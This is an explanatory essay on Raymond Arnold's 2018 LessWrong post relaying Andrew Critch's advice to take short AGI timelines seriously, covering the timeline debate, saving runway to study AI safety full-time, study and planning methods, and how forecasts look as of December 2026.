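# "Taking AI Risk Seriously": Andrew Critch's 2018 advice on planning for short AI timelines

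## What the post claimed and why it told readers to act

*“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* is an essay that Raymond Arnold published in January 2018 on LessWrong, a site for discussing reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Arnold thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can, might arrive within ten to twenty years. He also considered it an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He urged readers who agreed to save money, set aside long stretches of time, learn how AI was developing and work out what they could do about it. Much of this advice came from Andrew Critch, a mathematician then working on AI safety in Berkeley, California.

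### Who wrote it

Critch finished a mathematics PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and then traded stocks by algorithm in New York. From 2015 to 2017, according to his website, he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. By January 2018 he was working full-time at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He also ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit he had founded to give research groups practical help. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates BERI's incorporation to February 2017 and records a gift of about $5 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn that December. Critch could therefore see money arriving in the field while he struggled to find people he could hand work to, and that shortage motivated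 most of his advice.

Arnold, who posts as Raemon, describes himself in *The LessWrong Team* as an organiser of the LessWrong community since 2011. He wrote the first half of the post and its closing note in his own voice, and said he had phrased each sentence in his half about as strongly as he felt it. The rest is his account of several conversations with Critch, written in the first person as if Critch were speaking. Arnold labelled it a paraphrase, so it is second-hand evidence of what Critch believed. He was willing to defend some of Critch's opinions and thought others worth serious consideration without necessarily endorsing them, but he did not say which group each opinion belonged to. Critch was too busy to answer comments.

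Arnold called the arrangement an experiment. Busy people's ideas tend to stay in private conversation, and he wanted to see whether someone less busy could make them public by writing them up. Arnold also said he now gave Critch the benefit of the doubt, because Critch had often said something that sounded ridiculous and then persuaded him after an hour or two of argument.

The post later became associated with MIRI, which did not publish it. *MIRI's February 2018 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to it as a recent LessWrong post by Critch. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reposted the newsletter on 27 February. In November 2018, Arnold crossposted the post to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

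### Three claims and a forecast

Arnold opened with three claims:

1. A person's AI timeline, their estimate of when AGI will arrive, should be shorter and more explicit in 2018 than it was two years before.
2. Anyone who had been waiting for something concrete to happen before worrying could stop waiting. Their timeline, whatever it was, should now be changing particular decisions.
3. Donating money helps, but the field has more need of people who will put effort into becoming useful.

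Critch's most drastic suggestion, that people with enough savings quit their jobs to study AI, grows out of the last of these.

In 2016, Arnold would have guessed that AGI was anywhere from 25 to 100 years away. In 2018, he thought it plausible within ten years (by 2028), quite possible within twenty (2038) and quite likely within thirty (2048), but he gave no percentages. In the post's paraphrase, Critch expects "serious changes of some sort" within ten years, which is a looser claim than AGI, though he also remarks that there may be only ten years left.

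Arnold relied on game-playing programs as evidence. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had built a program that learned to play many different Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. Its AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, sooner than people had expected. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017, and its designers had improved on AlphaGo by making the system simpler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, emphasised this simplicity in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He argued that AlphaGo Zero's small number of components counted against the view that no single laboratory could pull far ahead because each new use of AI would need many components from many firms. He wrote that if other companies could not copy AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's specialised chips or DeepMind's expertise in using ideas that were already public.

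Arnold also listed those chips, called Tensor Processing Units, since better hardware might let developers succeed by brute force without the best algorithms. He added that companies do not announce everything they are working on, and that programs seemed to go from worse than humans to better than humans at a task within months. He dismissed the AI researchers who put AGI decades away. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had surveyed them, and their average answer changed greatly with the wording of the question, so Arnold concluded that they had no real model. That seems fair, but it only removes a reason to believe in long timelines and does not provide evidence for short ones.

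The contrary evidence he took most seriously came from *Performance Trends in AI*, by the blogger Sarah Constantin (2017), which charted progress in several fields and found much of it roughly linear. In Go, exponential growth in hardware produced only linear growth, or less, in Elo rating, a score based on players' results against each other. If a rating R rises with the logarithm of hardware H, so that R = a + b log H, and H grows exponentially at rate g, then R gains the same amount, bg, every year. Constantin argued that faster progress would also require better algorithms.

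How reassuring this is depends on the scale. A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program that gains a constant number of points each year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. Arnold was not reassured, for a different reason. He thought that even if Constantin was right, the likely result was a moderate takeoff starting a couple of decades later, which would still change the world within his lifetime and faster than he expected people could recover from mistakes.

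He then conceded that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his ten-to-twenty-year figure came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and that there was a decent chance those people were in an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it. Many apparently independent opinions may then rest on very little evidence. His habit of deferring to Critch adds to this worry.

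### Was there any news since 2016?

One commenter disputed the claim that timelines should have shortened in the previous two years. The Atari results and AlphaGo dated from 2015 and early 2016. The commenter saw most later advances, such as better image generation, as incremental work within the same paradigm, with Google's neural translation system of November 2016 as the one real surprise. To the commenter, all of this was consistent with a temporary boom that would end once researchers had made the easy advances. The commenter could imagine AI and science speeding each other up, but distrusted the idea because it was so easy to make up.

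Arnold replied that he should probably "walk back my claim somewhat", or at least justify it better. He said he had focused too much on AlphaGo, and that rereading Constantin while he wrote had already calmed him slightly. He now preferred to talk about three years, which covered all three of his DeepMind milestones, and he still thought games were the domain most relevant to AGI.

Another commenter argued that incremental progress matters because it draws money and programmers into the field. The reply was that a boom in web development had not produced more theorists of computation, and that a boom in commercial machine learning might likewise add few people working on AGI.

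The concession weakens the first claim most, because someone who had fully taken AlphaGo into account in the spring of 2016 had only AlphaGo Zero and a translation system as later reasons to update their views. It weakens the second claim much less, because that claim was aimed at people who had seen the evidence, whatever its date, and had changed nothing in their lives.

### Baumann's one to two per cent

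Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), published a fuller reply that autumn. In *Thoughts on short timelines* (Baumann 2018), which he also posted on the EA Forum on 23 October, he argued against the view that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. He put the chance at no more than 1 to 2%.

His main argument was that if AGI were ten years off, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time, and he saw none comparable to AlphaGo in the two and a half years since the Lee Sedol match. By ground-breaking he meant serious progress towards general intelligence, such as a system that trains on a single game and then plays many other board or video games well.

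Baumann considered two ways progress might speed up later and doubted both. AI would have to be highly intelligent already to improve itself, so self-improvement could not explain how it reached that level. More money would help little if talented researchers were the scarce resource, and interest in AI might be about to fall. He also argued that technologies with steady investment usually improve smoothly, as cars did in speed and computers did in memory.

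He also rejected the argument that 10% is a modest guess because nobody knows. The same reasoning would give a 10% chance each to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. With twenty such events, all independent, the chance of at least one in a decade would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but such events have historically been rarer than that. On deferring to experts, he noted that people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to spend years thinking about it, which skews any sample of experts. He also noted that financial markets showed no sign of expecting AGI soon.

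A reader named Matthew answered with probabilities of at least 20% by 2030 and at least 40% by 2040. He thought intelligence scaled with computation and needed few special insights. To make the disagreement testable, he offered to bet that within about a decade machines would, among other things, do high-school mathematics and write text that readers could not reliably tell from a journalist's. Another reader, Brian, did not necessarily dispute those predictions but doubted they were relevant. He thought the hard part of AGI was coordinating many narrow skills, and he proposed doing the whole job of a corporate executive as a better test.

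### Both forecasts in December 2026

Matthew was far too cautious about mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what AI systems helped produce over ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. A 16-year-old produced some of the other results with her own AI pipeline, which she ran from a laptop. These results make it hard to maintain, as Constantin did in 2017, that AI can't think deliberately about concepts.

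The people building these systems now talk about AGI arriving within years. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's view is that AGI is close. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He sets a high bar for it, requiring human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. One test he proposes is whether a system that knows only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity.

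Hassabis has a company to promote, and people often complain that such talk is hype. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen. If Hassabis's estimate is stretched by the same factor, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2035. This extrapolates Todd's finding well beyond the period he tested, but even 2035 falls before Arnold's twenty-year mark.

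VentureBeat's article stops short of declaring a singularity because human researchers still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. This is a serious objection, close to Brian's point about coordination, but the gap it describes is much smaller than the one sceptics pointed to in 2018.

The ten to twenty years that made Arnold's post alarming would also now count as a long timeline. Helen Toner (2025), in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalled an 8,500-word essay from 2016 that defended a chance of just over 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. When Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote her piece, leading companies were forecasting human-level systems within one to five years.

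Arnold's forecast looks good, though it is hard to be wrong in calling something "plausible". Baumann's ten years run until October 2028, so his forecast can't be scored yet. If AGI has not arrived by then, his 2% will have been slightly more accurate than Matthew's 20%, because he gave 98% to the actual outcome and Matthew gave it 80%. If AGI has arrived, Matthew will have given that outcome ten times the probability Baumann did. The result could depend on how AGI is defined. Baumann preferred to use the term only when autonomous machines contribute at least half of the world economy, and as of December 2026 they contribute nowhere near that much.

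His reasoning has already held up less well than his probability estimate. He said he would expect a stream of ground-breaking results if AGI were near, and there is now such a stream. General-purpose models also have much of the breadth he asked for, although they gained it by training on an enormous range of material rather than by transferring skill from a single game. Applying his argument today would give a far higher probability than his.

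### Readers who agreed and did nothing

Arnold was writing for people who knew and accepted the arguments that AI is dangerous but were not acting on them, so he did not try to convince anyone of the danger. He explained this to a puzzled commenter who asked whether it should have been a fourth claim. He referred everyone else to Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, known as the Sequences, and to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. He told his intended readers that timelines had shortened even among people who already took them seriously.

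The same commenter asked whether Arnold would have told a farmer in the 1700s to stop working, learn engineering and think about what the industrial revolution would look like. The commenter suggested that "wait and see" was also a good strategy. Arnold did not directly answer the question about the farmer.

The comparison has some merit, because the farmer could not have steered industrialisation, would have guessed wrongly about most of it, and had a farm to run. But his situation differed from that of Arnold's readers in two ways. Industrialisation took generations, so a farmer could adapt or leave it to his grandchildren, whereas Arnold was describing a change that might come in the middle of his readers' careers and might not allow a second try. The farmer was also one of millions, while another commenter, who was organising a study programme, put the field of AI safety at about 50 researchers,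 so one more capable person would have been a noticeable addition.

These answers are convincing for readers who want to reduce the risk. They are less convincing for readers who only want to avoid being caught unprepared, though Critch, as paraphrased, recommends full-time study to them too. Those readers had little to lose by waiting, and the commenter reasonably complained that the post never made clear what readers were supposed to think about.

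Another critic found the whole post obvious and wrote that most people on LessWrong could have worked it out unaided. The critic thought the real obstacle was psychological, because people cannot take certain beliefs seriously without first doing difficult work on themselves. More facts would mostly reach people who already agreed, and might push a few into acting from guilt or social pressure, which was "pretty useless". Arnold partly agreed. He had gained less from Critch's facts than from the experience of taking the matter seriously, which had depended on his state of mind that year. He would consider the time well spent if a couple of readers in the right circumstances got a quarter of that value from the written version.

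The same critic told everyone to share the post until their friends were sick of it. Another commenter objected that experts who came across it would see a radical forecast with little argument behind it and conclude that people worried about AI did not know what they were talking about. This commenter also thought AGI possible within a couple of decades, putting the chance at 10 to 20%, but mainly because nobody knows what it would take to build. Arnold mostly agreed that the post should not serve as a public document, though he still wanted its contents to become common knowledge.

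## Saving money and taking time off work

Arnold asked Critch what people should do if they wanted to donate to AI safety or other work on existential risk. As Arnold recalls in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, Critch said that people with enough savings to live on for three years without an income should quit their jobs and pay for their own time. They should study the AI landscape full-time, work out what to do and then do it.

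Arnold thought this "felt a little extreme" and attached several conditions. The savings had to be enough to live on comfortably for three years, not just enough for instant noodles. The time off work would last only about six months to two years, and the rest of the money would let people finish learning before they started to worry about running out. Someone who stays calm with less than a month's money in the bank could save less. The advice was also meant for people who could already direct their own study towards a vague goal, knew how to think, and were not in the middle of plans that seemed comparably important.

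One commenter read the advice as a call to spend three years on AI safety research, which sounded "pretty desperate and suboptimal". The commenter thought it more important to convince powerful people of the danger, just as a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb would have needed to. Arnold took the blame for the misunderstanding and said he had meant one or two years off, after which people's next steps would depend on their skills. They would need to know what they were talking about to persuade governments, direct donations or even pick a good organisation to work for.

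Arnold says the core idea was that investing in your ability to think, learn and act matters more than donating every spare dollar. That idea is much easier to accept than quitting a job. In his closing note, he also suggests milder options, such as earning enough goodwill at work to take weeks off now and then, or finding a job that involves thinking about the future.

### Why Critch wanted people more than donations

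In Arnold's paraphrase, Critch says that people get things done through hierarchies because one person can attend to only so much. Some people work on specific problems and report to others who watch the bigger picture, who in turn report to people with a still wider view. Critch placed himself below the top. He said he struggled to be useful to people like the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who regularly talked to leaders in government and industry.

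In 2018 this hierarchy could be only a couple of layers deep, because few reliable people understood both the technology and the politics between organisations. Someone who knew the theory might miss the political nuances, and someone who had once understood both might fall behind as the technology changed. So Critch couldn't delegate a complicated assignment and trust the result. He had more work for the next six months than he had time for, and nobody else had the skills, credentials and contacts to do it.

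Arnold wrote in the comments that giving a newcomer enough context to be useful took several long conversations or a joint project. If the newcomer lacked these abilities and still needed constant direction, the mentor ended up with more work and little help. Money had become less scarce, because over ten years a few online discussion groups had grown into organisations with millions of dollars, backed by funders who had millions or billions more. He concluded that one more person with time to think was worth more than one more person earning to give (taking paid work to donate part of the income).

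This explains why Critch wanted people who had prepared themselves, but a year of private study may not prepare them for the job he described. People can learn machine learning from books, but they mostly learn how organisations deal with each other by working in them, and someone who quits to read loses some of that chance. They also may not gain credentials or contacts.

### Who should pay for the time off

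Critch thought major donors should fund people who had no runway, but that even a major donor could afford to do it only a few times. He also thought it was hard to judge which individuals deserved the money, and that if word got out that a donor was considering it, people would ask for money whether or not they were any good. He made an exception for donors who already knew someone they trusted highly.

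Cost seems the weaker of these reasons. At $50,000 a year, supporting one person for three years would cost $150,000, so Jaan Tallinn's $5 million gift to BERI would have paid for 33 people, when the field had only about 50. Choosing the 33 would have been much harder than paying for them. BERI did open a grants round for individuals later in 2018, with a budget of $750,000 and a selection committee.

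Self-funding avoids the problem of choosing whom to fund, because a donor who pays for a stranger to take two or three years off may get nothing for it, while the person who takes the time gains something anyway. Critch reasoned that the whole world might soon change, so it was in anyone's interest to have thought about it. A reader on the EA Forum asked what someone with no altruistic motive would do with this understanding. Arnold gave an off-the-cuff answer, which he did not attribute to Critch. He suggested learning skills such as programming, owning shares in the right companies and preparing psychologically for change. He added that in many scenarios the best selfish plan was to help make AI go well. These benefits look small next to a year's lost salary, since buying shares doesn't require a year of full-time study.

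### Give 1%, save 10%

In November 2018 Arnold turned the advice on saving into a rule for newcomers to effective altruism. His EA Forum post *Earning to Save (Give 1%, Save 10%)* recommends giving about 1% of what is left after rent and other major necessities, and saving at least 10% of net income. Arnold still thought that donating 10%, as many effective altruists pledge to do, was a good long-term aim for people who did not plan to change careers, but he wanted savings to come first.

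He argued this partly from experience. He had once quit a job with about six months of savings, ended up needing 18 months' worth, and was homeless for a while. He also argued that local groups can help members through a lost job or a mental health crisis only if some of the other members have money or a spare room. He retold a story, which he couldn't source, about a hedge fund employee who donated everything, then left to start a charitable project and had to ask the same community for money.

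Arnold recommended 12 to 36 months of runway. In *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*, a 2015 article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd recommended at least 6 to 12 months for most people and up to 12 to 24 for flexibility. Todd commented under Arnold's post that 80,000 Hours already told people to cut their donations to about 1% until they had saved enough to live for 6 to 12 months.

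The gap was wider than these figures suggest, because the two men counted runway differently. In Todd's example, someone with $10,000 who spends $1,000 a month has ten months of runway, or twenty if they could quickly and comfortably halve their costs by moving in with their parents. Arnold refused to count the extra ten months. He had lived with his parents for a while and found it stressful, partly because it cut him off from people he could exchange ideas with. He had also rented out his home on Airbnb to survive, but the work took up his attention, and he wanted people on leave to spend theirs on important problems.

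Reviewing the post later, Arnold wrote that he was not particularly attached to the numbers in his own range. He thought six months was too little for most people, but couldn't say whether the right figure was closer to 12 or 36 months.

Several readers objected to giving only 1%. One pointed out that the average American gives about 2% of their income, so a movement built around giving might look less generous than the public. Many members had joined because they admired people who lived frugally and gave 10% or more, and outsiders might doubt that those who promised to save now and give later would ever give. Another reader, deluks917, rejected the idea that someone earning more than the median household in one of the world's richest societies could not afford to be generous.

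Arnold replied that he had called 10% impractical as a default, not impossible, since some newcomers had student debt, high health costs or very low pay. A reader who agreed with him had felt pressure to donate 10% while earning $10,000 a year, and thought keen young members often gave more than they could afford. Survey data that deluks917 cited suggests this was unusual, since the median donation among effective altruists who reported incomes above $10,000 was 4.28% of income. But the median shows little about the most committed newcomers, who are also the people most likely to quit a job on Critch's advice. As a compromise, one reader set aside 10% for donations but kept it in the bank as a reserve until all the savings together covered six months.

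Other comments questioned what people would do with the runway. One warned that a grant usually means someone experienced has approved a project, whereas people who fund themselves may never have asked for anyone's opinion. The self-funding Critch recommended spares donors the problem of judging people, but it also removes that check. The commenter deluks917 thought that few people who tried to get a job in effective altruism succeeded. Arnold disagreed. He said new projects needed websites, tax returns and board members, and thought a person of average competence who knew the right people could often help, though he accepted that the movement couldn't absorb tens of thousands of such people.

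### How long the saving takes

Suppose someone saves a share s of their take-home pay and spends the rest. R months of runway then cost R(1 − s) months' pay, and each month of work adds s. Ignoring interest, the runway takes

R(1 − s)/s

months to save. A higher savings rate helps twice, because the money builds up faster and each month off costs less.

deluks917 had set out a budget to show that a New Yorker on a salary of $55,000 could afford to give. After tax and basic healthcare, this person takes home $2,970 a month and spends $1,130 on rent and utilities, $120 on a travel card and $800 on everything else. That leaves $920 to save or donate. Saving all of it would make the savings rate s about 31%.

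| Share of take-home pay saved | Time to save six months of runway | Time to save one year | Time to save three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 years 6 months | 9 years | 27 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 31% (the full $920) | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 3 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |

Someone who started with no savings in January 2018 and saved the full $920 would have three years of runway in September 2024. If they expected AGI in ten years, taking two years off would leave them a little over a year to use what they had learned. If they instead quit with one year of runway, they could leave work in the spring of 2020, study for six months, keep six months' money for finding a job, and still have about seven years before they expected AGI. Donating half of the $920 would double the time needed to save in either case.

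Arnold's minimum of 10% is too slow for this timeline. Saving at that rate takes nine years to reach the bottom of his recommended range and 27 to reach the top. A return of 5% a year above inflation would only cut the 27 years to about 17. He did write "at least", and he wanted a rule almost anyone could follow from the start. But a person who took his 2018 forecast seriously would have had to save far more than 10% or settle for a shorter runway. 80,000 Hours notes that runway matters less to people who think it especially important to act now, which describes Critch's audience well. Critch was talking about people who already had the money.

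Arnold responded to the New York budget by suggesting that the attention needed to keep to it might be better put toward earning another $20,000 a year. An extra $1,000 a month in take-home pay, all of it saved, would indeed cut the wait for three years of runway from 80 months to 38.

Someone who expects AGI soon might also use money they would otherwise save for retirement. The 2026 LessWrong post *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* argues that people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050. A commenter replied that they should build up capital, because their labour may soon be worth almost nothing. If so, using up savings on time off is riskier than it looked in 2018, since there may be no job to go back to.

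Critch also encouraged people to spend money to save time. He suggested a bigger monitor, a tablet or a large paper notebook, since people can keep only about seven things in their heads at once. He recommended taking cabs so they could think and write on the way, having food delivered, and paying a personal trainer because exercise matters. He suggested hiring a personal assistant for odd jobs, though learning to use one well had taken a lot of practice.

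A notebook is cheap, but regular spending of this kind leaves less to save. If the New Yorker spent $200 a month on cabs and delivered meals, they would have $720 left to save, and each month off at the same standard of living would cost $2,250 instead of $2,050. Saving three years of runway would then take more than nine years instead of less than seven. The advice to spend this way suits people who already have their runway, or whose pay is high enough that $200 hardly matters.

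### The case against asking people to fund themselves

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post made the broadest objection, though they admitted to overstating their view. They read the post as describing a path into AI safety in which people save money, study hard in isolation, do research, publish papers or impressive posts, and only then get noticed and start talking to others in the field.

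The commenter thought this would select for somewhat arbitrary qualities: the ability to build up money, very strong motivation, a tolerance for long periods alone and a knack for turning insights into papers. Some talented people would give up too much by living on their savings for years. Others would get depressed working alone on existential risk, and others would be drawn at first more by interesting research problems than by fear of extinction. People working alone would also miss important ideas that the field had not published. The commenter asked why AI safety should train people so differently from physics or machine learning.

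They also thought the post hid a personal sacrifice, which they called the opposite of moral hazard because the individual takes the risk and mostly other people benefit. They wrote that the community could reduce that risk fairly easily, but that this way of thinking gave it no reason to. 80,000 Hours had already suggested a way to share risk, in which four people who each have a one-in-four chance of losing their job pay $5,000 a year into a common pot instead of each saving $20,000. But such a pot insures against bad luck and would be hard to extend to people who quit on purpose.

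A commenter on LessWrong had given nearly the opposite advice about isolation. They described a group of depressed people in Berkeley who were trying to do roughly what Critch suggested. The commenter argued that when friends admire each other for helping with AI risk, every failure damages a person's self-esteem, as happens among graduate students who judge each other by their research. They recommended studying alone, even far away from others doing the same, and keeping friends outside the field.

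Arnold replied to the EA Forum critic that the post was advice for some additional people, given what others were already doing, and not a plan for the whole field, which also needed mentoring and training programmes. The time off was for learning about the problem, and afterwards people might write papers, manage a team, run operations or start a project. He agreed that there were probably better ways to learn skills than independent study. But mentors were scarce, so the field had to favour people who could manage without one, though he did not think this ideal. He believed Critch wanted people for the middle of the hierarchy, who could run new projects without constant checking and so make room for others who needed guidance.

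This answers the comparison with physics well, since Arnold agreed that the field should train people in other ways too. He did not answer the point about sacrifice. The selection problem also remains, because the middle of the hierarchy needed people who understood organisations and could work between them, while Critch's advice was easiest to follow for people with well-paid jobs who liked working alone.

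## Learning, thinking and making plans

When Arnold corrected the commenter who had read *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* as a call to do safety research, he restated Critch's advice as five steps:

1. Save enough runway.
2. Quit work, or rearrange life in some other way, to get time to think clearly.
3. Find out what is going on. This means following the AI industry, the debates among safety researchers, and the relevant politics in governments and companies.
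4. Work out what to do, including which skills to learn first.
5. Do it.

Step 4 might lead to research or to one of the other jobs Arnold had mentioned, such as directing donations or running operations. He thought all of them required at least some technical literacy, though he didn't say how much.

This seems right for a donor, who has to tell a promising research project from a hopeless one. It is less obviously right for an office manager, who mainly needs the knowledge once, when choosing an employer, and could ask a well-informed friend instead.

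### What to study

"Taking AI Risk Seriously" paraphrases Critch as saying that it is hard to choose what to read, because the field changes quickly and little of the worthwhile material is written for learners. His general rule is to think about how minds work and follow what AI developers are doing. He advises readers who don't understand a development to find out what background it requires and learn it.

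Critch suggests studying statistics for anyone who can't feel the difference between 0.1% and 1%, or between a thousand and a million. Such a person will struggle to judge how much money is going into AI and what it is achieving. One commenter doubted that a statistics course would improve anyone's gut sense of probability, and expected playing with real data and plotting it to work better.

Calculus comes next, as background for most technical work, and then multivariable calculus and linear algebra for machine learning in particular. A neural network is mostly large tables of numbers, called weights, and linear algebra describes how it combines them with its input. Training changes each weight w a little at a time according to the rule

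w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L measures the network's error and η sets the size of the step. The derivative gives the direction in which the error grows, so the rule moves the weight the other way. Someone who can read that line can follow a good deal of a machine learning paper, and Critch wanted people to read the latest ones from DeepMind and OpenAI.

Arnold added that he had spent ten years thinking of himself as a non-technical person. He had recently started learning calculus and enjoyed it, and he felt a little silly for having waited.

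For people who still find the mathematics too much, Critch suggests instead finding technical people who seem to predict the future well and asking them how the world will change. Plans made this way are less flexible. Someone who has been told that AI will replace translators in five years can prepare for that, but if a surprising result comes out in the second year, they won't know whether it changes anything until they ask again. They also need some way to tell who predicts well, which is difficult when most of the predictions are about events ten years off.

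### A free weekend

Critch thought that long, uninterrupted work brings increasing returns. He saw half an hour, four hours and a week on one problem as different in kind. Since nobody can give every question a week, he used short blocks of time to decide how to spend longer ones. He might take half an hour to ask how useful it would be to think about something for four hours, then use a longer block to decide whether it deserved even more time.

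Arnold's closing note suggests an easier way to start. People who have never spent three hours trying to solve a complex problem would first do that with whatever problem feels nearest to them. The next step is to spend three hours on AI, thinking about what needs doing, what skills they have or could learn, and what plans they might carry out. They would then spend a full weekend on it, and after that change their lives so that they regularly have large blocks of time.

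Suppose Nora, a web developer, reads the post in February 2018. She has a full-time job, four months of savings and a free weekend. She has often spent whole afternoons tracking down a bug, so she can skip the practice problem. On Saturday morning she writes down six questions, such as whether safety groups need programmers and whether she should go back to university, and thinks about each for half an hour. In the afternoon she spends four hours on the most promising one. She spends seven hours in total, instead of the 24 it would have taken to give every question four hours.

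If Critch is right that four hours of thought can reach things half an hour can't, half an hour may be too short to test what four hours on a question would be worth. Nora will tend to pick questions that look promising at once, and other people have probably already thought about those. She could partly correct for this by occasionally giving a long block to a question that did badly in its half hour.

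### Showing the plan to other people

On Sunday Nora writes a plan to study machine learning in the evenings for a year and then apply for engineering jobs at safety organisations.

Critch recommended writing plans like this in a Google Doc, with their reasoning, and sending them to other people for comments. Writing a plan down lets the planner see all its assumptions at once, and readers with different outlooks can catch blind spots. Persuading them to read it properly is also practice for the harder job of persuading people to help carry it out. Critch thought the field had too few plans that people in several organisations with different goals could work on together, and that planners first had to learn how each organisation thinks.

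Critch counted agreement among two to four people who think in different ways as evidence that a plan is worth doing. The more their thinking differs, the stronger the evidence. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, and a plan starts with a 25% chance of being good. Three independent approvals multiply the odds by (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8, and raise that chance to 66%. If the three reviewers think so alike that they always agree, their approvals count as one, and the chance rises only to 37.5%.

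Critch suggests talking first to generally smart people in one's own social circle, who are likely to share one's assumptions. He then suggests approaching people at various organisations other than the main spokesperson or head of research, since the best-known people are usually the busiest. Arnold passed on a tip from someone who was happy to answer short, clear questions. The tip was to name the decision, list the considerations already weighed and ask whether one more is relevant. Vague requests for an opinion of OpenAI or MIRI were less welcome, partly because the sender might be an undercover journalist.

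Nora could therefore write that she is thinking of studying for a year before she applies, that she has considered the cost and the delay, and that she wonders whether employers require that study. Matthew Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, commented on the post that MIRI was hiring engineers and did not need them to know AI alignment research well, so asking could have saved her most of a year.

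### Getting stuck

Graves was answering a real software developer who enjoyed studying alone but feared losing years to the recommended reading. The developer lived in the American Bible Belt, knew nobody nearby who would take the subject seriously, and didn't know when they would be ready to contact anyone.

Graves, who was not giving MIRI's official view, advised reading broadly and going deep only on what was interesting. He compared this to software, where it's often better to pick a problem and learn the tools it needs than to build a general toolkit and then look for a use for it. He also advised getting in touch too early rather than too late, because the worst that could happen was getting a stock email with some links. He thought posting a whole plan to a group for reactions would probably get a faster reply than emailing one person.

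This fits Critch's rule of learning whatever background is needed to understand a puzzling development, but fits his list of subjects less well. A conscientious reader could easily treat the list as a syllabus and spend a year on calculus and linear algebra before reading any papers.

Other readers worried about how the work affects people's self-esteem. The commenter who advised studying away from other AI-minded people, and keeping one's friends separate, thought a group could not easily fix the problem itself, because its members would all have to stop caring at the same time about how good the others were at the work. The commenter still wanted people to follow what others in the field were doing.

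Some later advice warns of the opposite pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* (2023) collects the views of eleven unnamed experts on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. One expert advised anyone who takes such a job to keep people who worry about AI risk in their social life. Otherwise, they might befriend AI researchers and come to think the danger is overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that view. People surrounded by those who work on safety risk basing their self-respect on safety work, while people surrounded by those building AI risk forgetting that they came to reduce the danger. In either case, it helps to have some friends outside the group one works in.

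A commenter who had founded a university student group proposed small groups meeting for half an hour a week. Each member would report on the past week and set one habit goal and one performance goal, such as reading some chapters of set theory. The commenter expected this to make starting less intimidating, prevent burnout and steer people away from bad textbooks.

Arnold liked meetups but had two doubts. In his experience, gym partners soon stop training together once one of them misses a session, so people need to develop habits that don't depend on anyone else. He also thought the field badly needed people who could already get started and think on their own, because mentors had so little time. The commenter agreed that people had to be able to start alone, but didn't expect them to keep motivating themselves indefinitely through a lot of unfamiliar technical material. Learners in pairs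 could correct each other's small mistakes without using an expert's time.

Arnold was also cautious about endorsing RAISE, a volunteer project that ran study groups and was making an online course on AI safety, and he asked who was behind it. They were mostly young Europeans who had published little on the subject. RAISE closed in June 2019. Leong (2019) wrote in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* that it shut down because its attempt at a study found no significant improvement. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that the team had seemed to lack research experience and the technical background it was trying to teach. RAISE's founder admitted in *RAISE post-mortem* to having started as a bachelor's student with 10 to 15 hours a week for the project and little technical understanding of AI safety.

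Arnold was right to ask about RAISE, but its failure is weak evidence about study groups in general. In November 2021 the founder added to *RAISE post-mortem* that a new course in Cambridge looked likely to succeed, and attributed the difference to the course using existing materials instead of writing its own. That is encouraging for a small group like the one the commenter proposed, which would also have used existing textbooks.

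Arnold himself had once decided that the world was burning, and then grew more and more miserable for three years. He ended the post by comparing the next ten or twenty years to a marathon in which the aim was to cover as much distance as possible. People who raced for six months and then collapsed would not get far. If Nora worked 60 hours a week for six months and then gave up, she would put in about 1,560 hours, while ten hours a week for ten years would come to 5,200. Arnold accepted that an unsustainable sprint might be right at some point, but he didn't say how people would recognise when.

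### Taking a job in AI capabilities

Someone like Nora might also consider AI capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at what they do, in the hope of being in a position to make them safe. Critch discussed this in an email that had appeared on LessWrong by May 2018, with his permission, as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. The email is in his own words, so it is better evidence of his views than Arnold's paraphrase.

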